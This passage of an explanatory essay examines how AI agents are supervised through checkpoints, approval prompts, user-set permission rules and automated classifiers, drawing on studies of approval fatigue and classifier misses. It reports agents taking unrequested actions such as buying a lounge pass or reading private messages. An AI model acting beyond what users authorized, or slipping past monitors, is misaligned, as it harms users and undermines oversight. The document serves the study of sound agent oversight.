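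A checkpoint helps only if the user notices what is wrong. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, people failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials. In two of these, the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, which was not clearly a mistake. In the other three, people saw that something was wrong but couldn't find the first error. Users may miss many more errors in ordinary work, since most people in the coding experiment missed silent defects.

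Let e now be the chance of an error somewhere between two checks, and h the chance that the user notices it. If she never rejects correct work, the chance that an approved interval is wrong is

e(1 − h) / (1 − e + e(1 − h))

For the weaker agent and a check every six steps, e is about 26%. If the user notices 60% of the errors, 13% of the intervals she approves are still wrong. The model treats these as correct, so if she later notices a problem, she will start her search after the step that caused it.

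Errors the user misses could also make the agent stop less often, by raising its estimated accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating this estimate after each success or failure, so it would rise if the software counted a missed error as a success.

The illustration and the experiment both assume that all steps are equally reliable, but the model doesn't require this. In one simulation, the researchers made four steps in the middle of a 16-step task less reliable than the rest, and the model put more checkpoints there. In practice, developers may not know which steps are less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that error rates varied sharply between steps even in arithmetic problems where every step had the same form.

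### Stopping before risky actions

The model also accounts only for time. Sending a confidential file to the wrong person may take no longer than saving it, but the consequences are much worse. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions require a stop before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

OpenAI describes three levels of control for its Operator agent, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

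Whether users want an agent to ask for confirmation may depend more on whether they can undo the action than on how important it is. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, high stakes alone didn't seem to make people want a confirmation. They wanted one when an action was hard to reverse and visible to others, though the study couldn't separate the effects of the two.

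An agent that stopped only before irreversible actions would rarely interrupt its user. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of almost a million sampled agent actions appeared irreversible. Claude, the company's AI model, classified the actions from limited context. Nearly half of them came from software engineering, so the share may be quite different in other work.

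An agent can also stop when it is uncertain, as Morae does. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents ask before acting, separates requests for information from requests for permission. An agent that finds two files called "final_report" needs to ask which one the user means. Even when it is clear which file the user means, the agent should ask permission before deleting it.

Each of these rules misses some errors. An agent that stops only when uncertain won't stop for a mistake it makes confidently. One that stops only before irreversible actions may write a wrong formula without stopping, because the user can change it later. Regular checkpoints don't depend on the agent recognizing a problem, but the next one may come after the agent has sent the email. Pista's rule of stopping after changes to data or calculations would suit the spreadsheet, but the agent would also need to stop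 before sending the forecast.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared stopping every time with stopping selectively. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

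| When the agent asked | Average number of questions | Unrequested actions blocked | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| When an AI model judged it necessary | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| According to rules the user had set | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, users chose whether the agent could act freely, had to ask first or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the agent then asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people the agent asked about everything. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel protected. Yan also recruited extra people for this group alone, so the groups may have differed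 in other ways.

The AI model asked at the right times, covering all seven unrequested actions and only three others, but people still approved 46% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, 88% of the people who were asked about every action allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. But about a third of that group also let the agent read private messages, so asking at the right time doesn't guarantee that people will refuse.

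### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running commands or changing files.

According to Anthropic's February report, new users turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts it.

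The company interprets this as people changing strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the people who keep using the tool may have worked differently from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more corrections.

On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). These categories also come from Claude's own classification.

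Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users who rejected a plan may also have changed their minds rather than found an error. Still, the figures suggest that people engage more with occasional plans than with frequent permission prompts.

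In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who stops dangerous commands at the testers' average rate would have to answer about 7,350 prompts to stop one. At five seconds each, that would take more than ten hours.

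The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people at work may be more careful. Anthropic also published the results to justify making the automated check the default. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The fall is also a problem for the checkpoint model, which depends on people checking the fiftieth stop as carefully as the first.

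The content of the prompts also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went through without individual approval. In 31, the prompt didn't tell users enough, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on their files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, allows whatever code the script contains to run. A prompt that said "this will permanently delete 40 files" would be much easier to judge.

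Claude Code now stops mainly when an action seems risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because users can review and reverse the edits. For most other actions, a second AI model decides whether to allow them. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. In an early test, this model let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. In most of these misses, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. Anthropic therefore warns against using it to replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

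This kind of check screens for harmful or unauthorized actions, so it can miss ordinary mistakes. It would probably not stop an agent that dropped the sales manager's largest deal from a spreadsheet she had asked it to edit.
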